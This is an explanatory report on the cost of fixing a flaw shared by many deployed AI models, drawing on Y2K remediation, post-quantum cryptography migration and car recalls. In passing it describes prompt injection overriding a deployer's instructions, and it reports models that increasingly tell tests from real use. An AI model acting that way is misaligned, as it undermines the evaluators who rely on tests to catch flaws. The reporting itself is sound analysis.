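# The cost of fixing a flaw shared by many deployed AI systems

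## How one AI flaw reaches many systems, and what fixing it involves

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A company sets these numbers by training the model on text, images or code, after which the model can answer questions, write programs or sort documents. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can pay that, so most organisations that use AI build on a model somebody else trained. A bank's complaints desk, a clinic's note-taking tool and a programmer's coding assistant may all send requests to the same model, and a defect in that model is then present in all three.

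Remediation means finding where a known flaw is present, repairing it, delivering the repair, checking it, and correcting the damage the flaw caused. Carmakers and software companies have decades of experience with this, but the record for AI models is short. A provider can often change a model at one central point, which no carmaker can do with a car. But products built around the model may depend on its old behavior, and some copies of the model are out of the provider's reach.

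### From a model to a working product

The provider is the company that trains or supplies a model. The deployer builds the model into something and runs the result. Each product, workflow or internal tool that depends on the model is an integration. Besides the model, an integration contains prompts (written instructions sent to the model with each request), ordinary code, connections to data and, in a well-run firm, tests. European law makes a similar distinction. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose AI model as a component, which becomes a general-purpose AI system once someone embeds it in a product.

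The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, divides the supply chain of generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. Most deployers control only the applications. Davis and colleagues give the example of Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's model, Claude, without warning. The cut-off disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. A deployer in that position cannot inspect the model for flaws or decide when they are fixed.

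### Where a flaw can sit

A flawed model can be deployed in four forms, and a repair reaches some more easily than others. The easiest to reach is a hosted model, which runs on the provider's or a cloud company's machines and takes requests over a network. The provider changes it once, and every integration that calls it gets the new version, whether or not the integration's developers want it.

A derivative model is made from an earlier model, either by training that model further (fine-tuning) or by training a new model on its outputs (distillation). It may inherit the earlier model's flaw, and because it is a separate file, a later repair to the earlier model does not fix it. Anyone can download, copy and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so the provider can publish a corrected version but cannot replace the copies on other people's machines.

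The remaining form is the output a model has already produced, such as program code, records, letters and decisions. This output remains even after the model is replaced or completely withdrawn. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine AI models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack, and the nine models made broadly the same errors.

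### Coding faults, security weaknesses and learned tendencies

A coding fault is a mistake in ordinary software, such as the program that passes requests to a model. An engineer can usually reproduce it and find the line of code that causes it. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who opened an account with a chat application and found four conversations in it that belonged to other people. The paper classes this as a privacy breach by the application, and the application is what needs to be repaired.

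A security weakness is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. It may be a coding fault, or it may lie in how a model handles text. In prompt injection, for example, hostile instructions in a web page or an email override the deployer's instructions. A weakness may do no harm until an attacker finds it, but news of it can attract attackers, which makes a slow repair riskier.

Training stores a learned tendency somewhere in a model's parameters, so there is no faulty line of code to correct, and the tendency may appear only in certain conversations. Researchers call it misalignment when such a tendency conflicts with what the model's makers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice.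 Their scores on standard tests were still close to those of more reliable models, so a deployer relying on the scores would not have noticed the problem. The FSB, which counts misaligned AI among the vulnerabilities of the financial system, acknowledges that methods for identifying and addressing it "are not well developed".

### How few models the rest depend on

NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported some use of AI. The best figures on whose models firms use come from finance, because regulators have asked. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 63% of industry respondents had internal workflows that run on outside companies' models. OpenAI supplied 76% of industry respondents,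 Google 57% and Anthropic 35%; many firms use more than one.

The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority asked firms about dependence more directly in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that respondents considered most important, and that three suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of the firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. The percentages are rough because about 100 firms completed the survey and they reported on themselves. The Bank of England's 2024 edition separated cloud providers from model providers, a distinction that matters for repair. The top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers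 that firms named, but only 44% of the model providers.

Large firms also tend to buy from several AI suppliers. In a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by a venture-capital firm, 81% of companies had three or more families of models in testing or production. This makes it easier to switch when one model fails, but it does not make a firm less likely to have the flawed model somewhere. The same survey of 100 executives found that 78% of the companies had OpenAI's models in production, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. (a16z is an investor in OpenAI.) A defect common to those models would have reached all of these companies, however many other suppliers they had. European Central Bank research, summarised in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*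 (2026), came to a similar conclusion: institutions that rely on one technology can run into trouble together, whatever each of them uses it for.

Ma and colleagues measured the extent to which publicly downloadable models descend from the same few models. They collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and software, and identified 2,975 models that these applications used. An automated program then followed fine-tuning records from each model to its ancestors and descendants. This produced a set of 109,211 models, of which 98,436 (90.1%) trace back to 161 root models. The longest line of descent ran to 40 generations.

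The 90.1% figure comes from a search that began with models already in use and then collected their relatives, which is bound to favour large families. The figure counts models, not users, and 2,498 of the applications had no more than 50 "likes". A model also does not necessarily inherit a flaw from its ancestor, since fine-tuning may weaken it. But anyone tracing a flaw in one of the 161 roots has to search its whole family until tests rule some members out.

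Bengio and colleagues call widely used models "single points of failure" because a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it, in several sectors at once. They add that faults are difficult to repair after deployment, since repairs disrupt operations.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Adding a second provider often gives limited protection because its models often fail on the same occasions as the first provider's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, on a second set of questions,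 between models with the same basic design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

Part of the reason is common ancestry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points to the large overlap in the data that providers train on, and to the practice of training models on text that other models wrote. Ghanem sets out what this does to a check. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that one model makes a mistake on task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that a second model fails to catch it. The share of tasks that end in an uncaught mistake is then

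P = E[*b*] · E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over all tasks and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the same tasks tend to defeat both models. Suppose each model fails on one task in ten. If the failures are unrelated, one task in a hundred slips through. If both fail on exactly the same tasks, it is one in ten, and the second model has contributed nothing.

In experiments, real systems fall between these extremes. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents from several companies write the same program, a simulated missile-launch decision, and ran the 48 acceptable versions on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the shared bugs came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among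 three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), voting did worse than the best single model. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

How much of this agreement comes from shared training is debatable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent answers would look like, and on which models and questions one includes. This objection partly applies to the 33% baseline, because test-takers with nothing in common will still tend to choose the same tempting wrong answer. For remediation, the cause of the agreement matters less than the agreement itself. A deployer who switches to another provider, or uses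 another provider's model to look for the flaw, has to test whether the second model has it too.

Uniformity can also make repair easier. A thousand integrations of one hosted model need only one correction at the source, while a thousand different models would each need their own. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning uniformity on a quick analogy with crop failure.

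### The stages of remediation

First, someone has to notice the bad behaviour and show that the model, not the surrounding code, is causing it. Tests before release will miss some flaws, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Automatic checking can miss flaws too. As already described, when Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have given the same ones.

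The next step is to make an inventory of every place where the flawed model is in use. Ma and colleagues collected 3,859 applications, but the underlying models were stated for only 2,008 of them. The FSB notes that some firms record a modified version of a supplier's model as the supplier's and others record it as their own, so a search of company records under the supplier's name would find only some of these models.

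A flaw can be repaired in the model, by further training or a rollback to an earlier version known to work, or around it, by changing the prompt or adding a filter that blocks certain outputs. Delivery means getting that repair into each integration. For a hosted model, this may take the deployer no effort. Elsewhere it depends on people acting, and they often do not. In Ma and colleagues' collection, 49% of the applications relied on software libraries with known vulnerabilities, and corrected versions were already available for about 70% of those applications.

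To verify a fix, the deployer must confirm that the flaw is gone and run regression tests to confirm that whatever worked before still works. For a coding fault, one well-chosen test may be enough to show that the flaw is gone. If the flaw is a learned tendency that appeared once in a thousand answers, a tester needs about 3,000 clean answers in a row to be 95% confident that it has become rarer, provided the test questions resemble real ones. The provider's own tests cannot replace this work. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the full system.

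The last stage is finding and correcting the code, records and decisions that the flaw has already affected. In practice the stages overlap. For example, a deployer facing serious harm will switch a tool off or replace it with a person long before the inventory is complete.

### What the work costs

A simple equation gathers these costs:

C = S + N·i + N·q·(f + v) + L

At a hypothetical firm that handles insurance claims, staff use 40 internal tools, all of which run on one open-weight model that the firm has fine-tuned. An employee notices that the model tends to omit exclusions when it summarises a policy. The firm has two engineers, who each cost $1,000 a day, and it pays a contractor to retrain the model while they work through the tools.

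| Letter | Meaning | The firm's figure |
|---|---|---|
| S | Repair at the source | $20,000 |
| N | Number of integrations | 40 |
| i | Cost of checking one integration | $500 |
| q | Share of integrations affected | 0.25 |
| f | Repair of one affected integration | $3,000 |
| v | Verification of one repaired integration | $2,000 |
| L | Harm and lost service meanwhile | $40,000 |

Checking all 40 tools costs $20,000. Ten of them depend on policy summaries, and repairing and verifying those ten tools costs $50,000. Retraining and losses bring the total cost, C, to $130,000. Repairing the model itself accounts for about 15% of that total.

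L depends on how long the work takes, and therefore on the other terms. The checks take 20 engineer-days and the repairs take 50, so two engineers need seven weeks. During those weeks, staff read policies by hand, which costs an extra $4,000 a week, and cleaning up old claims adds $12,000. If all 40 tools were affected, the work would take 22 weeks. Repairs and verification would rise to $200,000, L would rise to $100,000 even if the clean-up cost stayed the same, and the total would be $340,000. In the original case, adding two engineers at the same daily rate would halve the seven weeks and save $14,000.

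If the firm had used a hosted model, the provider would have paid S once for all its customers. The firm and every other deployer of the model would each still have had to cover the terms containing N, which, unlike S, grow with each new integration.

The equation also assumes that each repair works the first time. If two of the firm's ten repaired tools fail verification and have to be repaired and verified again, the firm spends another $10,000 on engineers' time and reads policies by hand for another week.

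## The year 2000 problem: a simple fault in millions of programs

For decades, programmers stored the year as two digits, so 1974 became 74. Many computers were therefore going to misread dates after 31 December 1999, and in the second half of the 1990s companies and governments searched their software for this fault, known as the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. The fault was simple, and engineers understood its cause and could reproduce it by setting a clock forward, but repairing it still cost the United States about $100 billion. Most organisations had to repair their own programs, so in the equation for the cost of remediation, the repair at the source, S, was small, and the terms containing N made up most of the cost.

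### Why two digits, and what went wrong

In 1998 the US Senate set up the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Its report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), puts the price of memory in an IBM computer of the early 1960s at about $1 per byte, and each byte held one digit. Leaving out the "19" saved about $2 for every date in memory. It also saved space on punched cards, which held only 80 characters.

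Programmers knew about the defect but expected somebody to replace their programs long before 2000. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K services in the 1990s, quotes Alan Greenspan in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). Greenspan, who wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and later chaired the Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress that nobody had imagined the programs lasting more than a few years, and that they were therefore very poorly documented. Even after memory became cheap, new software had to exchange data with old software, so the two-digit format stayed in use.

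The fault shows up in a simple subtraction. The Senate committee's example is the time from 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005:

2005 − 1998 = 7 years

A program that keeps only two digits calculates

05 − 98 = −93

and if it ignores the minus sign, it returns 93 years. On a loan of $1,000 at 5% simple interest, the borrower would owe $4,650 in interest instead of $350. Some programs would stop when they met such a result. Others would carry on and produce wrong records that nobody noticed until much later.

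A related fault made the date on many personal computers jump back to 1980. Some programmers had used the year 99 as a code for the last record in a file, and others had forgotten that 2000, unlike 1900, was a leap year. Microprocessors inside machinery were a separate worry. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Commerce Department, explains that a pump or a traffic light may measure elapsed time by subtracting one clock reading from another. If the year changed between the two readings, the device could register an enormous interval.

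Failures began well before 2000, because many programs handle future dates. Cap Gemini, a consulting firm, followed 128 large American companies and found that 7% had experienced a Y2K problem by December 1997, and 37% had three months later.

### From inventory to contingency plan

The work began with a list of every program and device that might handle a date. Thomas once addressed 60 departmental IT directors from a single large British group, and none of them was confident of being able to rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had made corrections in their own private copies of the code, left no notes and then moved to other jobs. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. (Log4j, a component hidden inside other software, forced companies into a similar search in 2021.)

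The next step, assessment, was to decide which items on the list would fail. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% of them had a function that depended on the date, and 4% of those, or about three controllers, had a year 2000 problem. So q, the share of affected units, was roughly 0.4%, but Kraft had to pay for 832 checks to find that out. It could not skip any of them, because a faulty controller might leave food undercooked.

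Engineers could fix an affected program in two main ways. One was to expand the year to four digits. This removed the ambiguity permanently, but every file, database and program that shared the dates had to change together, including those of suppliers and customers. The cheaper way was windowing, which left the stored data unchanged and added a rule for inferring the century. A program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The year where the century switches, here 20, is called the pivot year. Under this rule, 98 becomes 1998 and 05 becomes 2005, so the program again calculates a seven-year term for the loan.

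Louis Marcoccia, who managed data for New York City's transportation division, estimated that correcting the program logic instead of the dates could cut repair costs by 35% to 60%, according to Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?*. But a programmer could easily overlook one of the many places where the logic needed correcting, and connected systems had to agree on the pivot, the two-digit year that separates dates in the 1900s from dates in the 2000s. If a company's pivot is 20 and its supplier's is 50, the company's system will read a contract's end year of "30" as 1930, while the supplier's will read it as 2030.

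Many companies replaced their old systems altogether. Thomas recalls that most could not resist adding new features, which made the projects late. As the end of 1999 approached, they cut testing short, and some of the new systems failed afterwards.

Testing was the most expensive stage. Brown and Campbell cite experts who put it at up to half of the total cost. They add that searching for errors and testing together made up most of the bill, while the corrections were relatively cheap. These are expert estimates, and "up to half" is a ceiling, so they don't give an exact share for each stage, though the order of costs is clear enough.

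Testing was expensive because repairs can introduce new errors. QSM, a company that sells software for estimating projects, expected this to happen in 7% to 12% of corrections. Some experts Brown and Campbell consulted found that 5% to 10% of repaired software still had defects after extensive checks. A company that had repaired 200 systems could therefore expect 10 to 20 of them to have defects.

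Engineers usually tested for the fault by setting a system's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. A Swedish utility tried it on a nuclear reactor's computers in 1998, expecting nothing to happen, and the reactor shut down. Engineers also had a short definition of success, which the British standards body, BSI, published as four rules in January 1997: no date may interrupt operation, calculations must behave consistently before and after 2000, the century must be clear wherever systems store or exchange dates, and systems must treat 2000 as a leap year. A deployer checking an AI model for a learned tendency has no equivalent test and no similarly short definition of success.

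Contingency plans covered whatever the tests had missed. Firms built up stocks, prepared to work by hand and kept extra staff on duty. Japan planned to have 100,000 computer specialists on call on New Year's Eve. In one survey, about 10% of businesses had decided to repair equipment with embedded chips only if it failed. That was sensible where a failure would cost little and could be reversed, but unacceptable for a chemical plant.

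### A dollar a line

Estimators usually priced the work per line of code, counting every line in the inventory whether or not it needed changing. In 1997 QSM simulated the repair for a medium-sized company with 200 systems and 18.4 million lines. It assumed that programmers would add or change 6% of the lines and that a month of one person's work cost $14,583. Over 1,000 runs with varying inputs, the cost averaged $1.09 a line and ranged from $0.36 to $3.19. The average works out to about $20 million for the whole company, or roughly $18 for each line added or changed.

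An estimate from the railway company Union Pacific is similar. It expected that 100 people would need one year to convert 12 million lines. At QSM's labour rate, that is $17.5 million, or $1.46 a line.

Both figures are forecasts. In 1996 estimators quoted $1 to $2 a line for business software and expected more than $4 by 1998, because skilled programmers were becoming scarce. According to Thomas, the cost instead fell to a few pennies a line once automated tools became good at finding and correcting the dates. Thomas gives no data for this, but it fits the experience of countries that started late and still finished. A dollar a line is a reasonable figure for work that began around 1997, but probably far too high for a late starter with good tools.

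The fall in price may also mean that the Mason Shoe Company of Wisconsin had budgeted realistically when it set aside $500,000 for three million lines, or 17 cents a line. QSM's model gave $3.27 million, and QSM concluded that the company had most likely underestimated the cost.

### What the totals count

The best-known forecast of the repair cost came from Gartner, a market research firm, which multiplied 575 billion lines of code by $1.10 a line to get about $600 billion worldwide. Input, a rival firm, forecast $56 billion. Charles Billingsley of Input objected that roughly 80% of date routines played no part in calculations and could stay as they were, which would cut Gartner's figure to $120 billion. Bruce Hall of Gartner replied that somebody still had to check the code to find out which routines mattered. One client had found about a million date routines in 55 million lines, and 75%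 of those routines might need repair.

Capers Jones, a specialist in software costs, forecast that the year 2000 problem would cost more than $1.6 trillion, including over $300 billion for lawsuits and damages. QSM found that consultants' estimates ranged from $300 billion to $1.2 trillion, excluding legal costs.

Most later accounts repeat Brown and Campbell's estimate of $100 billion for the United States, about $365 per resident. They put spending at about $30 billion a year from 1997. According to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion*, the total covers 1995 to 2001 and includes repairs that the Commerce Department expected after the date change. Part of the $100 billion was therefore still a forecast when the study appeared in November 1999. Some of the money bought new systems that firms would have needed a few years later anyway, so the loss to the economy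 was smaller than the total.

On 1 January 2000, John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K effort, put worldwide spending on fixes at $200 billion, half of it American, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists several competing totals, including one from the research firm International Data Corporation (IDC).

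| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, forecast | $600 billion | World, checking and rewriting code, no legal costs |
| Jones, forecast | Over $1.6 trillion | World, with over $300 billion for lawsuits and damages |
| Brown and Campbell, November 1999 | $100 billion | US government and business, 1995 to 2001 |
| Koskinen, January 2000 | $200 billion | World, governments and companies, half in the US |
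| IDC, in the Senate's final report | $320 billion | World, of which $134 billion in the US |

Koskinen and IDC disagree mainly about the cost in other countries, which Koskinen puts at $100 billion and IDC at $186 billion. Organisations had no common way to account for the work, and the Senate committee thought the worldwide cost might never be known. Thomas prefers $300 billion to $500 billion but calls the evidence for it poor.

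Even $500 billion is less than Gartner's forecast. If Koskinen was right, Gartner's forecast was three times the actual cost, and Jones's was more than six times the actual cost even without the legal costs. Anyone who estimates the cost of an AI repair by multiplying the number of integrations by a fixed price also risks overestimating, because the price may fall sharply once people have built tools for the job.

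### Why budgets were too low when forecasts were too high

The organisations that had to pay made the opposite mistake and underestimated the cost. In 1997 the US federal government had budgeted $2.3 billion for the next two and a half years. By February 1999 the expected bill was above $7.5 billion, according to the Senate committee's first report. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, eventually counted $8.34 billion, and Koskinen said that the total had passed $8.5 billion. Koskinen's figure is 3.7 times the original budget, though the later figures include work done before 1997.

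Agencies had set their budgets before they knew what they owned. The Senate committee heard that many firms and public bodies found during the work that their inventories were inaccurate or did not exist. The Defense Department knew of 9,300 computer systems running 112,000 programs, not counting those of the intelligence agencies, and expected to pay $1.1 billion. Its top computing official already thought the figure would rise. Many agencies had also started late and were competing with private firms for the same programmers. Congress then made an additional $3.35 billion available in emergency funds, equal to about 40% of the final bill. The totals alone do not show how much each of these causes contributed.

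Under QSM's rule of a dollar per line of code, the Defense Department's repairs would have cost $10 billion, and consultants suggested $30 billion. Both estimates were too high, since the entire federal government spent only about $8.5 billion.

Companies' first estimates were also too low. The Senate committee compared earlier and later figures for ten large firms. AT&T's rose from $300 million to $900 million and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million, while Xerox's rose by only 16%. Together, the ten estimates rose 77%, from about $2.0 billion to $3.5 billion, using the midpoint where a company gave a range. The committee chose these firms to illustrate rising costs, so the average firm's estimate may have risen less.

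### Was the money wasted?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the threat had been a myth or a swindle by consultants. Their best evidence is a comparison of spending between countries. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which worked under the United Nations, used telephone lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. Thomas reproduces its figures for 1999, when spending was about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. If American spending had prevented a disaster, one would expect disasters in the countries that spent less, but none had one.

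A similar argument applies within the United States. In one survey from before February 1999, more than 40% of the country's 14 million small businesses did not plan to do anything about Y2K. These businesses did not suffer a wave of failures either.

The Senate committee, which had urged organisations to spend, offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use diagnostic tools and experience that American organisations had already paid for. They also had fewer computers, with fewer connections between them. Multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Elsewhere, operators set clocks back, switched to manual work or kept staff on standby. Small businesses probably also benefited from others' repairs, since their suppliers had corrected much of the software they used.

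Failures also went unreported. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described incidents in those countries.

These replies explain how the low spenders avoided trouble. But if keeping staff on standby and setting a clock back were enough for an Italian utility, an American one could perhaps have managed with less than a full repair. Still, not everyone could have waited for someone else to build the tools.

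Test results are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because they show what would have happened to a particular machine without repairs. A Swedish reactor would have shut down, and Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP Exploration told its consultants that a single error they had found on its oil platforms justified the whole programme. Some of the faults that were missed did serious harm. A laboratory computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

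The argument that Y2K spending was wasteful is strongest for embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. The prediction fell to 0.001% after tests in the last quarter of 1999, but by then companies had already spent heavily on tracing and replacing equipment. Thomas, whose own firm sold Y2K services, says that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy new models.

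The repair of business software was largely justified. Much of the work on chips turned out to be unnecessary, but that was hard to know before someone had tested the chips.

### What windowing postponed

Windowing postponed the problem. A program that reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 works until the end of 2019, then reads 20 as 1920. For a loan from 1998 to 2021, it calculates a term of 1921 − 1998 = −77 years instead of 23.

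Many of the people who chose this method in the 1990s assumed that their programs would be gone before the window closed, just as programmers in the 1960s had assumed theirs would be gone before 2000. In January 2020 New Scientist reported that parking meters, cash registers and a wrestling video game had failed because of old windowing repairs. Other programs have later pivots, and Thomas warns that nobody knows how many are still running. A sliding window, which moves with the current date, avoids the expiry but still cannot distinguish a four-year-old from a 104-year-old.

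An AI deployer who adds a filter to catch a model's bad answers makes a similar choice. The filter is cheaper than retraining, but the flaw stays in the model for as long as somebody maintains the filter.

### What the deadline did

Nobody could postpone 1 January 2000, so the date put much of the pressure on firms that a regulator would otherwise have had to apply. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they would need certified systems before the auditors could approve their accounts. This moved the problem from the computer department to the board. Visa first asked banks to stop issuing cards that expired in "00", and later prepared to charge banks monthly if their terminals still rejected them. Firms identified the systems they could not operate without and worked on those first. The Senate committee thought it remarkable that so many computer projects kept to strict timetables,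 given how often such projects run late.

The deadline also allowed experienced programmers, including some who had written the faulty code, to demand very high salaries. QSM pointed out that every software project has a minimum duration, which extra staff cannot shorten. A company that started with less time than that had to leave something out, and often it skipped testing or chose a temporary patch. Once the date had passed, companies were no longer under pressure to replace those patches.

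### Replacing encryption, with no date on the calendar

Organisations are now doing a similar job with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a computer check that a message or software update is genuine. It relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers to solve. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve those in common use, so the US standards institute, NIST, has issued post-quantum standards based on other problems. Organisations have to find the old algorithms in their websites, networks, devices and archives, replace them, and test every connection where both ends must agree on the algorithm.

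As with Y2K, the vulnerable component, in this case a cipher, is everywhere, and few owners have a list of where they use it. But the Y2K deadline was known, and nobody knows when a quantum computer large enough to break these ciphers will exist. A break may also go unnoticed, because the attacker has every reason to keep quiet, whereas a date fault produces a wrong bill or a stopped machine. Attackers can also record encrypted messages today and read them later, so the repair may already be late for secrets that must be kept for many years.

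In a July 2024 report to Congress, the White House estimated that federal agencies would need about $7.1 billion, in 2024 dollars, to migrate to post-quantum cryptography between 2025 and 2035. The estimate excludes national security systems, which handle classified and military information. It is slightly less than the federal government spent on Y2K, even before adjusting that spending for inflation. If it grew by the same factor as the 1997 Y2K budget, it would reach $26 billion. One precedent is limited evidence, but agencies produced both figures before they had finished identifying the systems they needed to change.

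An executive order of June 2026 also changed the schedule behind the estimate, moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later, the budget office told agencies to migrate in phases and submit a plan (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to inventory their public-key algorithms and deal with equipment they cannot update. New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, under a rule that predates the December advisory.

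Some who delayed their Y2K repairs paid less, because others had built the tools by then. They could wait safely only because they knew the deadline. By contrast, the NSA argues that delay raises costs, according to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026).

A discovery by AI companies prompted the NSA's urgency. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both are bringing the migration of their own systems forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

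The effect on other organisations' dates is less clear. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the administration had further accelerated its effort, but the federal deadline Otto gave that day was still 2030. Google had already set itself a target of 2029. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, called for migration "as soon as possible" in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised a "measured approach" for most others.

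The new standards may not be permanent either. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It sees no practical way to break them but is "somewhat less confident" in them in the long run. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns against confusing this research with the undisclosed weaknesses, which concern cryptography already in use. An organisation that finishes its migration in 2030 may have to change algorithms again, whereas a four-digit year will work until 9999. In its advisory, the NSA gives as much weight to how easily an owner can replace an algorithm as to the algorithm's strength, because a system bought today may run the same cryptography for years.

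## Vehicle and medical-device recalls: how many units get repaired

A recall is an organised effort, voluntary or ordered, to repair, replace or withdraw a product already in use. Most organisations with a year 2000 problem repaired programs they ran themselves, but in a recall the manufacturer has to arrange repairs to products that other people own. Those owners may have moved house, sold the product or thrown away the recall letter. Regulators have been able to order car recalls for decades, while powers to order the withdrawal of an AI model are much more recent.

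A recall's completion rate is the share of affected units repaired by a given time. For American cars, it usually ends up between two-thirds and three-quarters. Carmakers that can send repairs wirelessly get close to 100%, but in two prominent cases the regulator has since questioned whether the repair worked.

### An airbag that became more dangerous with age

An airbag inflator is a metal canister of propellant that burns within a fraction of a second in a crash, filling the bag with gas. The Japanese supplier Takata used ammonium nitrate, according to Insurance Journal's *16.7 Million Recalled Takata Air Bags Still Unrepaired and on U.S. Roads* (2018). Years of heat and humidity damage this propellant until it burns too fast, bursts the canister and drives pieces of metal into the car. The inflators in the main recall had no desiccant to absorb moisture. Meier noted in *NHTSA Aims to Speed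 Up Takata Airbag Repairs* that nobody had reported a failure in an inflator with a desiccant.

Takata inflators became more likely to burst with every hot summer, unlike programs with two-digit years, which were as faulty in 1975 as in 1999. Slow repairs therefore left the most dangerous inflators in the oldest cars.

The list of affected cars also kept growing. Tom Krisher of the Associated Press wrote in late 2017 that the recalls had been under way for more than 15 years. In October 2015, American recalls covered 23.4 million inflators. By the end of 2018 they covered 50 million. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) gives about 67 million, from 19 carmakers. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US road safety regulator.)

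Small recalls can also miss affected vehicles. In February 2025 Volvo Trucks recalled 13 electric trucks because of loose hardware inside their battery packs, and by July it had raised the number to 174. The battery supplier, which BorgWarner had bought, had also sold packs to other truck and bus makers, and most of them had to expand their recalls too. In October 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into how the companies had chosen which vehicles to recall, because many of the additions followed failures in vehicles outside the original recall. An AI provider's customers could easily make the same mistake if they checked only the products where someone had already noticed the flaw.

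### Repairing the highest risks first

Suppliers could not make enough inflators for carmakers to replace tens of millions at once. At first each carmaker looked for parts on its own. In November 2015 NHTSA set up a Coordinated Remedy Program, which sorted vehicles into priority groups so that the most dangerous would get parts first. Older cars in hot, humid places such as Florida and the Gulf Coast ranked highest. Carmakers had already favoured these areas, and in October 2015 the completion rate there was 29.5%, compared with 22.5% nationally.

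Some carmakers replaced recalled Takata inflators with new ones of the same type while they waited for a better design. A new inflator was much safer than a ten-year-old one, but it would decay too, so the owner had to come back for a second repair.

Twelve major carmakers missed the December 2017 target for the highest-priority groups. Together they had repaired 65% of 20 million vehicles, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Wants to Meet with Automakers about Missing Takata Recall Deadline*. NHTSA wrote to them in May 2018 to ask for meetings. Missing NHTSA's target had no automatic consequence for a carmaker, unlike missing the year 2000 deadline.

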